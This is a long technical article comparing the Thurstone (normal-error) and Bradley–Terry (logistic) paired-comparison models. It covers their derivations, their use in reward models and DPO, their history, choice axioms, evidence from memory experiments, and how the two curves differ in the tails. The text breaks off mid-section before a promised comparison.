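# Normal or Gumbel errors: Thurstone (probit) and Bradley–Terry (logit) models in learning from paired comparisons

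## What do the two models assume about a person comparing two options?

Paired comparison is a way of measuring things that have no natural scale, such as the taste of a roast or the quality of an essay. People look at two options at a time and report only which they prefer. Food companies run taste tests this way, chess federations treat each game as a comparison of two players, and developers of large language models collect choices between pairs of answers to train a model to give answers people like. Getting scores from such data requires a rule that links scores to choices. The rule must allow for noise, since people disagree with one another and sometimes give inconsistent answers themselves.

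Most of the literature uses one of two rules. The Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, treats the noise as normally distributed. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference in scores. That function follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. Bradley–Terry is the usual choice for reward models, the neural networks that developers train on comparisons to score any response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the standard starting point.

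Take a single judgement. A person reads two answers, i and j, to the same question and picks one. Both models give each answer a latent score, an unobserved number sᵢ or sⱼ, which also goes by the names utility, strength and reward. On the occasion of the judgement a random amount, the error ε, adds to each score, and the person picks the answer with the larger sum:

choose i if sᵢ + εᵢ > sⱼ + εⱼ

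Economists call a model of this form a random utility model. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone described the same mechanism for a person comparing samples of handwriting. The excellence the person perceives in a sample varies from one look to the next, so the person can judge the same pair differently on different days.

The error can come from differences between people instead of inconsistency within one person. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that every annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias for or against each answer, so the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the pair. The algebra stays the same, but the assumed error distribution might not be as plausible. Thurstone thought a normal distribution was a safe assumption for a group of judges as long as the group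 was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the samples. A pool of annotators would be split this way if half liked long answers and half disliked them.

Both models also make some simplifying assumptions unrelated to the shape of the errors. They assume that each answer has one fixed score regardless of which answer it is compared with, that there are no ties, and that the person always chooses the answer with the larger sum, however small the difference. Thurstone conceded that this last assumption is probably not quite right for very small differences, but he ignored the effect.

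### From errors to choice curves

Moving the errors to one side shows that i wins exactly when εⱼ − εᵢ < sᵢ − sⱼ. The probability of that event is

P(i over j) = F(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where F is the distribution function of the error difference εⱼ − εᵢ, the function that gives the probability of its falling below any given value. F is the choice curve: it turns a score difference into a choice probability. Statisticians know it as the inverse link function. To get from a random utility model to a formula, one only has to work out F.

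With normal errors this takes one line. The difference of two jointly normal variables is normal, so if the errors have the same mean,

P(i over j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/d)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d is the standard deviation of the error difference. This is the probit form. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation 1, then d = √2, about 1.414. That is the simplest of the five cases Thurstone distinguished, his Case V; his full formula also allows for unequal spreads and for correlation between the errors. Under Case V, an answer whose score is one unit higher wins with probability Φ(0.707), or 76%.

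Gumbel errors take a little more work. Write wᵢ for exp(sᵢ), a positive number that Bradley and others call the "worth" of an option. If εᵢ has a standard Gumbel distribution, then the sum sᵢ + εᵢ falls below a value x with probability

exp(−wᵢ exp(−x))

and its density at x is the derivative of this, wᵢ exp(−x) exp(−wᵢ exp(−x)). Now suppose the sum for i comes out at x. Answer i wins if the sum for j lies below x, and for independent errors that has probability exp(−wⱼ exp(−x)). Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all values of x gives

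P(i over j) = ∫ wᵢ exp(−x) exp(−(wᵢ + wⱼ) exp(−x)) dx

The two exponentials have merged into one because the product of two Gumbel distribution functions is again a Gumbel distribution function, and this is what makes the integral easy. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns it into the integral of wᵢ exp(−(wᵢ + wⱼ)t) from zero to infinity, so

P(i over j) = wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The last expression, the logit form, is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). This function is also the distribution function of a logistic variable, so the difference of two independent standard Gumbel errors is logistic. An option that scores one unit higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins 88% of the time. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the Gumbel derivation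 to Thompson and Singh in 1967.

The Bradley–Terry curve is symmetric even though its Gumbel errors are skewed. A standard Gumbel variable has a long right tail and a mean of about 0.58. But the difference between two independent standard Gumbel variables is symmetric around zero, as it is for any two independent errors with the same distribution.

For a single pair, the individual errors matter only through their difference, and different kinds of errors can produce the same distribution of differences. Anything that raises both answers equally, such as a judge's generous mood, cancels out. Hamilton and colleagues also derive wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) by assuming that the perceived strength of each option follows an exponential distribution with mean wᵢ. Taking logarithms of those strengths gives the scores sᵢ plus Gumbel errors flipped left to right. Choices between two options therefore cannot distinguish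 right-skewed from left-skewed errors of this kind, however many choices are collected. Gumbel errors are sufficient to produce the Bradley–Terry formula, but the formula does not require them.

One can also assume directly that the difference between two errors is logistic, without specifying the individual errors, as Sun and colleagues do at first. They then note a possible problem with three answers: the error difference between answers 1 and 3 must equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. They reply that these two differences are not independent, since both contain the error of answer 2. If the individual errors are independent Gumbel variables with a common scale, all three differences are logistic, so the assumption is at least coherent.

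### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding 10 to every latent score changes no score differences and therefore no choice probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the origin of the scale. They also cannot determine its unit, because doubling every score and every error does not change which option has the larger sum of score and error. An analyst has to choose both the origin and the unit by convention.

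Conventions for the origin and unit of the scores vary. To fix the origin, Zermelo, who published the logistic model in the 1920s, made the worths add up to a constant, and Bradley and Terry made them add up to 1. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper, that the scores, which are the logarithms of the worths, are now usually made to add up to zero. The size of the errors sets the unit. Thurstone used the standard deviation of a single error, Sun and colleagues use the standard deviation of the difference between two errors, and the logistic form uses the scale parameter of the Gumbel distribution.

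In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) works through a taste test of four versions of a product in which 112 of 140 judgements (80%) favoured version 2 over version 1. The standard normal curve has 80% of its area below 0.84, so version 2 leads by 0.84 standard deviations of the error difference, or by 1.19 in Thurstone's units. The logistic function reaches 80% at log(0.8/0.2), so the lead under Bradley–Terry is 1.39. All three numbers describe the same observation, so probit and logit scores can be meaningfully compared only after rescaling. On a matched scale, the two choice curves lie close together.

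So rewards can only be interpreted by comparing them, and a reward of 3.2 for an answer has no meaning by itself. Once the unit is fixed, a difference of 1 between two rewards under Bradley–Terry means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the answer with the higher reward.

### Fitting scores to choices

With only one pair, any choice curve can match the data perfectly, as the 80% example shows. The curve matters when the same scores have to explain several pairs. Four products make six pairs, but their scores supply only three free numbers, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The curve determines how the six probabilities are related.

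The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood: pick the scores under which the observed choices are jointly most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per judgement. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns maximising into minimising. What remains is a loss for each labelled pair, and it depends only on the margin m, the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one:

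Thurstone: −log Φ(m)

Bradley–Terry: −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The Thurstone scores here are in units of the error difference, so d = 1. Both losses equal log 2, about 0.69, when the two options have equal scores. Each loss falls towards zero as the chosen option's score rises further above the rejected option's, and grows without limit as it drops further below.

Bradley fitted the logistic model to the whole taste test, 372 judgements in all. The fitted scores, with version 1 at zero, are 1.57 for version 2, 0.75 for version 3 and 0.28 for version 4. They imply these shares:

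| Pair | Judgements | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 140 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 over 1 | 54 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 over 1 | 57 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 over 3 | 63 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 over 4 | 58 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 over 4 | 0 | none | 62% |

Every fitted share is within about four points of the observed one, and Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model. The last row gives a prediction for versions 3 and 4, which nobody tasted against each other. Both were tasted against versions 1 and 2, so the model can predict the missing pair from their fitted scores. A Thurstone fit would do the same with a slightly different curve.

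In both models, no finite set of scores maximizes the likelihood if the options fall into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. Moving the two groups' scores further apart then always raises the likelihood. This is common in small data sets, and it would happen in the taste test if every judge had preferred versions 2 and 3 to versions 1 and 4.

### Reward models and DPO

So far the scores form a table with one entry per option. This suits a public leaderboard of language models such as the Chatbot Arena, which Sun and colleagues cite as having 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so that each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, by contrast, the options are individual answers to individual prompts, and a typical answer appears in only one comparison. N answers then come with N/2 comparisons, while a reliable table needs on the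 order of N log N. A table also has no entries for new answers, which are what a reward model is meant to score.

The remedy is to compute the score from the answer itself. Statisticians did this for Bradley–Terry as early as 1973, when Springall made the score a weighted sum of measured features of each option. That reduces the problem to logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. As Lambert describes the usual design, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. The network scores the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ separately, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the average of

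−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the data set. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a computed margin. Putting Φ in place of σ gives a Thurstone reward model, with no other change to the network or the data.

All answers now share the same parameters, so a comparison between two answers also shifts the scores of thousands of similar ones. This is why the model can be trained on such sparse data. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that take a numerical summary of the text as input. If the true reward varies smoothly enough with that summary and training comes close to the best achievable fit, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The zero point of the reward scale is still arbitrary, and when people compare only answers to the same prompt, it is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Adding a different constant to the rewards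 for every prompt would not change the loss on any pair. If an answer to one prompt has a higher reward than an answer to another prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that it is the better answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of this freedom to do without a separate reward model. In the older procedure, developers train a policy, the language model that writes the answers, to earn high reward while staying close to a reference version of itself. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The policy π that does best on this objective gives answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives

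r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the margin. The rest goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a log-probability ratio in place of the score. The derivation uses the logistic curve only in the last step. The earlier steps come from the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference policy, so replacing σ with Φ is enough to give a Thurstone version of DPO.

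### A short history

Thurstone published his model in 1927. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic formula in 1928 or 1929 (sources differ), in a paper on chess tournaments. He fitted it by maximum likelihood to the New York tournament of 1924 but, as Glickman remarks, asserted the formula without any account of errors. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, gave Thurstone's Case V a firmer statistical basis by showing that the usual calculation is a least-squares estimate. In 1952 Bradley and Terry proposed the logistic formula again, apparently unaware of Zermelo, whose priority Bradley later acknowledged. In 1959 Luce derived it from an axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what other options are available. Researchers in machine learning took up comparisons much later. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement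 Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern approach to two independent papers of 2011 and note that many authors treat a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the seminal one. That paper used the logistic form, and later work on language models mostly kept it. Sun and colleagues observe that this literature did not state what the formula assumes about the people who label the data.

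## What reasons are there to expect normal or Gumbel errors?

Neither distribution was first adopted because of evidence about people. Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023) remark in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?* that psychologists assume normal errors mostly for convenience, and Zermelo gave his logistic formula without any account of errors. Most of the arguments for either distribution came later. Some describe a mental process that would produce the errors, while others start from a rule that choices ought to obey or from a property that makes the scores easy to work with.

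### Sums and maxima

The usual argument for a normal distribution is that many small influences cause the variation in what Thurstone called the "discriminal process", a person's perception of an item's quality. A reader may be tired, may have just seen a much worse answer, may skim the second paragraph or may happen to know the topic. If the effects of many such influences are independent and add up, their sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, whatever the distribution of each one, as long as a few of them don't account for most of the variation.

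Influences that affect both items equally do not have to meet these conditions. A judge's generous mood, for example, cancels out of the comparison, so moods can have any distribution in the population, as Andrich showed in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978). Only the sum of the influences that affect the two items differently has to be normally distributed.

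Errors can also follow other distributions. Suppose an answer contains a factual mistake that half of all readers notice, and that noticing it matters far more than anything else. The distribution of the answer's perceived quality then has two humps, and small influences will not merge them into one bell curve. The influences may also combine in a way other than addition. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) discusses how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has dependants, not whether there are one or five. Others just count how many features favour each patient. With such a threshold, a small fluctuation in how someone perceives a feature usually changes nothing, but occasionally it moves the feature across the threshold and changes a lot.

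The central limit theorem is also weakest in the tails. The sum of twelve independent uniform variables looks normal in a plot, but it can never lie more than six standard deviations from its mean. A judge with such errors would never choose a sufficiently bad option, whereas a judge with truly normal errors would choose it very rarely. So even where the central limit argument works, it supports the probit curve much better for close comparisons than for lopsided ones.

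Thompson and Singh's 1967 derivation of the Gumbel also starts from many small influences. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, they assumed that an item sets off many separate signals in the observer. Averaging the signals gives a normal distribution, while going by the strongest one gives an extreme-value distribution, which is the Gumbel if the individual signals are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential. A reader who judges an answer by its most impressive passage would be going by the strongest signal.

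One version of the argument from maxima needs no approximation. Suppose answer i makes three points and answer j makes one, the strengths of all four points are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the reader prefers the answer with the strongest point. Each of the four points is equally likely to be the strongest, so answer i wins with probability 3/4. In general, if the answers make wᵢ and wⱼ points, answer i wins with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. This holds for any continuous distribution of strengths.

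Whether people average signals or pick out the strongest one is a psychological question, and it could depend on the task. A reader might equally judge an answer by its worst mistake, which means taking a minimum. The errors are then Gumbel errors flipped left to right, which give the same logistic curve for pairs.

### Luce's axiom and choices among three options

Luce avoided assumptions about mental processes altogether. His choice axiom is a condition on choice probabilities when people choose from sets of different sizes. Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. The axiom requires that

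P(i from S) = P(i from T) / (sum of P(k from T) over all k in S)

Under Luce's choice axiom, if people choose among three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then without the third answer they must choose the first with probability 50/80, or 62.5%. Luce defended this for simple decisions by imagining that a person first narrows the options to a subset and then picks from it. Choosing in two stages should not change the final probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model follows from the axiom if we define the worth wᵢ as the probability of choosing i from the full set. The probability of choosing i over j is then wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ).

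The axiom implies a rule that involves only pairs, which is that odds multiply. If answer 1 beats answer 2 with odds of 2 to 1, and answer 2 beats answer 3 with odds of 3 to 1, then answer 1 must beat answer 3 with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 85.7%. I. J. Good derived the Bradley–Terry model from this rule alone in 1955. Thurstone's model instead adds the score differences on the normal scale, so the same two results imply 86.5%. Neither number seems more reasonable than the other. Cousins and colleagues require only that the first two probabilities determine the third continuously, and both models satisfy this condition. They also point out that experiments over several decades have found people violating stricter axioms like Luce's, especially when the context affects the comparison.

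John Yellott proved in 1977 that Luce's axiom, although it does not refer to errors, can determine their distribution. If a random utility model has independent errors with the same distribution for every option, and it satisfies the axiom for choices among three or more options, then the errors must be Gumbel, up to a change of origin and unit.

A special property of Gumbel errors is that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is duplicated the same number of times. Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee, first with one cup of each and then with ten cups of each, and every cup has its own independent error. The largest of ten standard Gumbel errors is again a Gumbel error with the same spread, shifted upwards by log 10. This shift is the same for tea and coffee, so the person picks tea as often as before. With normal errors, the largest of ten varies less than a single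 error, so the drink with the higher score is chosen more often when there are more cups.

Comparisons of two options cannot support the same conclusion. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, explains why using Fourier analysis, which breaks a distribution into waves. Paired comparisons determine only the distribution of the difference between two errors. From this we can recover the amplitudes of the waves in the distribution of a single error, but not their phases. He notes that crystallographers have the same problem with X-ray diffraction. Any error distribution with the same amplitudes as the Gumbel therefore gives the same logistic curve. The flipped Gumbel is one such distribution, and there are others that resemble neither.

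For three answers with worths 4, 2 and 1, Gumbel and flipped Gumbel errors give the same probabilities for every pair: 67% for the first over the second, 67% for the second over the third and 80% for the first over the third. But when a person picks the best of all three, Gumbel errors give 57%, 29% and 14%, as Luce's axiom requires, while flipped Gumbel errors give 61%, 29% and 10%.

If the difference between two independent errors is normal, each error must also be normal, so no other error distribution reproduces Thurstone's pair predictions exactly. Unlike an exact logistic curve, an exact probit curve in pair data would therefore identify the error distribution, assuming the errors are independent and share the same distribution.

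People can rank options by repeatedly picking the best of those left or by repeatedly picking the worst, and one would expect both methods to produce each ranking equally often. Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that this is impossible if Luce's axiom holds in both directions, unless the person is indifferent between all the options. Yellott traced the conflict to the skew of the Gumbel, which means that a flipped Gumbel is not a Gumbel. Normal errors are symmetric, so they give the same result in both directions. The conflict is small, though. For three options, a computer search found that the two probabilities of a ranking never differ by more than 0.05.

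### Win totals

A league table ranks teams by how many games they have won. In 1963 Bühlmann and Huber proved that when all pairs meet equally often, this is the best possible ranking in general only if the choice curve is logistic. The likelihood equations show where the logistic curve comes in. Write c for the number of times option k beat option j, m for the number of times they met, and p for the model's probability that k beats j. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of k to zero gives

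sum over j of g(sₖ − sⱼ) × (c − m p) = 0, where g = F′/(F(1 − F))

The term c − m p is the number of wins k had over j minus the number the model leads one to expect. The factor g is a weight, which depends on the choice curve F and its slope F′. For the logistic curve the slope is exactly F(1 − F), so every weight is 1 and the equation reduces to

total wins of k = expected total wins of k

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the schedule of comparisons is known, the rest of the results add no information about the scores. Under the probit, the weight on a result is about 1.6 for evenly matched options and about 2.4 for options two units apart, where a unit is the standard deviation of the error difference. The estimated scores therefore depend on whom an option beat as well as how often it won.

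Hamilton and colleagues give a proof that if win totals are sufficient for estimating the scores, the model must be Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results still leaves everyone with one win. If only totals matter, the two sets of results must be equally probable for any scores, which means that the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Thurstone's model violates this condition. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the reversed results are about 1.5 times as probable as the original ones. The original results include one large upset, C beating A, while the reversed results include two small ones, a combination that is more probable under normal errors. Under the logistic curve, the two sets of results are equally probable.

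If some options meet harder opponents than others, win totals remain sufficient under Bradley–Terry but no longer give the order directly, since ten wins against weak opponents imply a lower score than ten against strong ones. The model corrects for opponent strength through each option's expected wins. These properties make Bradley–Terry attractive for a league whose members want to know why they are ranked where they are, but they aren't evidence about how people make judgements.

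### Other routes to the logistic curve

The Bradley–Terry model also follows from matching expected to observed wins and maximizing entropy. Following work by Henery and Joe in the 1980s, Hamilton and colleagues derive its formula by looking for the choice probabilities that reproduce every option's win total and otherwise assume as little as possible, which means having the highest entropy. This is a good argument for an analyst who knows only the win totals, but one who has the result of every comparison has less reason to build the model around them.

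Their survey contains more than twenty routes to the Bradley–Terry model. In one, two players score points at random at constant rates wᵢ and wⱼ, and the first to score wins, so i wins with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). Stern showed that a race to many points approaches Thurstone's model instead. Another route uses the Rasch model from educational testing, which Andrich connected to paired comparison. Suppose an annotator approves or rejects each answer separately, and the probability of approval is a logistic function of the answer's score minus the annotator's standard. When the annotator approves exactly one of two answers, the standard cancels out and the approved answer is i with the Bradley–Terry probability. This route assumes a logistic curve for single judgements without justifying it. Another result proves that, of the suitable formulas, wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) uses the fewest arithmetic operations.

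We can infer little about human errors from the number of routes. Hamilton and colleagues describe several of the axioms as close to restatements of one idea, and many of the remaining routes concern games or what the analyst wants from a model.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data set that a reward model trains on. Suppose that for a given prompt, the winner comes from one distribution of answers, p₊, and the loser comes independently from another, p₋. Two particular answers y and y′ can then appear as winner and loser with probability p₊(y)p₋(y′), or the other way round with probability p₊(y′)p₋(y). The odds in favour of y are the ratio of these products, so they split into one factor for y and one for y′. That is the Bradley–Terry form, with score

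r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y))

This derivation involves no judge and no errors. A developer can make the assumption true by having a strong language model write all the winners and a weak one all the losers. If the strong model writes y six times in a thousand and the weak model twice in a thousand, y gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that the strong model writes twice in a thousand and the weak model four times gets log 0.5, or about −0.7, so the odds that y beats it are 6 to 1. The score measures how typical an answer is of the strong model compared with the weak one, not how much people would like it.

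When people label pairs, winner and loser are usually not independent. A mediocre answer tends to win against bad answers and lose to good ones, so we can infer something about the loser from the winner. Pukdee and colleagues also prove conversely that if Bradley–Terry describes the choice probabilities, some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities. The actual data need not come from that distribution. Developers can thus use the theorem to construct data that fit the model, but it leaves open whether ordinary human labels do.

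They also describe what training does when the labels do not fit the model. The average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, giving the most weight to the most frequent pairs, although this model may not put the options in the right order. The same decomposition holds for the Thurstone loss and model, because it follows from maximum likelihood and not from the shape of the curve, so it is equally reassuring about both models.

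### Experiments on memory

Psychologists have tested error distributions most directly in research on recognition memory. Typically, people study pictures or words and later try to pick a studied ("old") item from among new ones. Signal detection theory, the standard account, is a random utility model in which each item's familiarity is a fixed strength plus an error, and people pick the most familiar item. Experimenters can offer two, four or sixteen items at a time, so their tests avoid the limits of paired comparisons.

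Treisman and Faulkner ran such a test with sounds in 1985 and favoured normal errors, but they tested only six people, and the longer lists of sounds may have strained participants' memory. Robinson and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures, keeping all the alternatives on the screen. In their first experiment, people saw four coloured circles for a second and, after a short pause, picked the colour of one of them from 2, 4, 8 or 16 options, with 125 trials for each number of options. In the second, people saw five photographs of objects in a row and tried to find one of those objects among 2, 4 or 8 options, with 70 trials for each number. The analysis included 30 people in each experiment.

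The number of options on the screen should not change how well a person remembers the item. If a model is right, the memory strength it assigns should therefore stay the same as options are added. Robinson and colleagues fitted one model with normal errors and another with Gumbel errors, and got these average strengths:

| Experiment and model | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
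| Colours, normal | 1.79 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| Colours, Gumbel | 2.42 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 3.07 |
| Objects, normal | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.61 | not tested |
| Objects, Gumbel | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.30 | not tested |

Each model measures strength in its own unit, so only the trend within a row matters. The Gumbel strengths rise by 27% for colours and 35% for objects. The normal strengths show no steady trend for colours and rise by 13% for objects. With a single strength for all conditions, the normal model fitted better in both experiments, by about 3 log-likelihood units per person for colours and about 1 for objects. These differences are small but were consistent enough across people to be statistically clear. When the strengths could vary with the number of options, the two models fitted equally well.

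That is evidence against Gumbel errors of the kind that satisfy Luce's axiom. Other experiments have found problems with the simplest normal model. If old and new items have normal errors with the same spread, finding one old item among several new ones should be as hard as finding one new item among several old ones. Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, tested this symmetry and four other properties, including independence of the errors, and concluded that signal detection theory as a whole has a sound basis. Later, *A Critical Test of Signal Detection Theory in Visual Working Memory* compared the two tasks in 304 people and found a systematic asymmetry, like the one known from long-term memory.

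The test of symmetry relies on the assumption that an item evokes the same familiarity whether people are looking for old items or new ones. A study of detection tasks had cast doubt on this assumption, but Meyer-Grant, Kellen and Singmann ran another experiment and concluded that occasional guessing had probably contaminated the earlier responses. The asymmetry therefore seems to be real. A model with normal errors can account for it if old items have a larger spread than new ones, but this requires an extra parameter.

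Skewed errors account for it without one. Meyer-Grant, Kellen, Harding and Singmann propose flipped Gumbel errors, the distribution of minima, in *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* (2026). Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which the number of old and new items grows in step, much like the cups of tea and coffee. To see what each error distribution implies, suppose that a person who sees one old and one new item tells them apart 75% of the time. With two old and two new items, the chances of a correct choice are:

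| Errors | Pick an old item | Pick a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread | about 79% | about 79% |
| Gumbel | 75% | 84% |
| Flipped Gumbel | 84% | 75% |

The experiment supported the principle behind the flipped Gumbel, that accuracy stays the same when people pick a new item. The model also did well against the normal one on confidence ratings, rankings, forced choices and a task that combines detecting an old item with identifying it. However, a follow-up in visual working memory, *Are Recognition Decisions in Visual Working Memory Different from Recognition Decisions in Long-Term Memory?*, found signs that accuracy improved in both tasks, as it would with normal errors, though the results were ambiguous and the design had possible confounds. Good fits to rankings are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) found that an old model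 of Luce's, in which memory signals either cross a threshold or don't, fitted ranking and yes-or-no data at least as well as the normal model.

The memory experiments are weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry than against Luce's axiom. Robinson and colleagues found that the Gumbel model extends poorly from two options to many, but training a reward model on pairs doesn't require that extension. If the flipped Gumbel is right, the logistic curve is exactly right for pairs, even though Luce's axiom fails for triples.

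It is unclear how much of this carries over to judgements of quality. A memory task has a correct answer, and the experimenter can collect hundreds of choices from one person under the same conditions, so the errors are lapses and fluctuations within that person. When annotators compare two answers from a language model, a large part of the "error" is disagreement between people who want different things. The memory results do not show how such disagreements are distributed. Even one person may judge quality by a different process, since picking out a familiar photograph takes a moment, whereas comparing two long answers or two kidney patients can involve reasons, thresholds and rules of thumb. One could test this by asking the same people for the best and for the worst of two, four and eight answers, and checking which error distribution gives stable scores.

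## How different are the two curves, and can data tell them apart?

Developers usually train reward models on pairs, though, and pairs give evidence about the errors only through the choice curve. The questions are then how far apart the two curves are and how many choices it would take to detect the difference.

### Matching the scales

To put both curves in common units, let z be a score difference in probit units (standard deviations of the error difference), and let one probit unit equal k logit units. The Bradley–Terry curve is then σ(kz), and k should bring it as close as possible to Φ(z). The best k depends on what "close" means:

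| Criterion | k | Largest gap between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Same steepness at zero | 1.596 | 1.8 percentage points |
| Smallest possible largest gap | 1.702 | 0.95 percentage points |
| Same standard deviation | 1.814 | 2.3 percentage points |

The first value comes from matching the slopes at zero, which are 1/√(2π) for Φ(z) and k/4 for σ(kz), so k = √(8/π). Gündüz and Fokoué (2015), in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions*, use its inverse, √(π/8), or about 0.63 probit units per logit unit. The third value, π/√3, is the standard deviation of a standard logistic variable. It does worst because much of the logistic distribution's standard deviation comes from its tails, so matching the standard deviations makes the two curves differ in the middle.

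The usual scaling constant is 1.702, often rounded to 1.7. *Four Reasons To Use Logit* (Zorn, 2016) cites a 1994 article by Camilli for its history. With this constant, the Bradley–Terry curve gives the better option a slightly higher chance of winning than the Thurstone curve does up to a score difference of about 1.2 units, and a slightly lower chance beyond that. The gap is widest at about 0.57 units (72.5% for Bradley–Terry against 71.6% for Thurstone) and again at about 2.04 units (97.0% against 97.9%). Andrich treats the two models as numerically equivalent because the rescaled curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere.

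### The tails

A bound of one percentage point means little when the probability itself is a small fraction of a point. Call it an upset when the option with the lower score wins. On the matched scale, the chances of an upset are:

| Score difference (probit units) | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.60% | 4.5 |
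| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | 35 |

At a difference of four units, Bradley–Terry implies one upset in about 900 comparisons and Thurstone one in about 32,000, but the two probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The logistic tail is easy to work out. If d is the score difference in logit units, the chance of an upset is

1 − σ(d) = exp(−d)/(1 + exp(−d)) ≈ exp(−d)

since the denominator is close to 1 when d is large. For the normal tail, write φ for the standard normal density, and integrate it from z upwards by setting the variable equal to z + u:

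1 − Φ(z) = φ(z) ∫ exp(−zu − u²/2) du, with u running from zero to infinity

When z is large, exp(−zu) shrinks almost to nothing before u²/2 has grown enough to matter. Dropping u²/2 leaves an integral equal to 1/z, so

1 − Φ(z) ≈ φ(z)/z = exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π))

At four units this gives 0.0033%, against an exact value of 0.0032%.

Under Bradley–Terry, the exponent is linear in the gap between the options, so each further probit unit makes an upset about 5.5 times rarer, however far apart they already are. Under Thurstone, the exponent is quadratic, so this factor grows with the gap: it is 17 between two and three units, 43 between three and four, and 110 between four and five.

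A pool of annotators with normal errors can also produce the heavier tail. Andrews and Mallows proved in 1974, as Zorn notes, that a suitable mixture of normal distributions is exactly logistic. Suppose some annotators are careful and others careless, but all have normal errors. Results for close pairs then mostly reflect the typical annotator, while upsets between distant options come mainly from the careless ones. With the right distribution of carelessness, the pool follows the Bradley–Terry curve even though each annotator follows Thurstone's model. Upset rates in pooled data are therefore evidence about the pool's curve, but only weak evidence about any one person's errors.

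### How many comparisons would it take?

A single pair fits both models perfectly, but three options are enough to separate them, provided that all three pairs meet. Suppose that answers A, B and C are equally spaced, that judges compare each pair equally often, and that the judges really do follow Thurstone's model. An analyst fits Bradley–Terry to their choices. If p is the true probability of a result and q the probability under the fitted model, the expected difference in log-likelihood per comparison is

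p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. Its average over the three pairs, at the best fit, measures how much evidence against Bradley–Terry is left after the scores have adjusted to the data.

Take a near-even set first, with neighbouring answers 0.25 probit units apart, and then a lopsided set, with neighbours 1.5 units apart:

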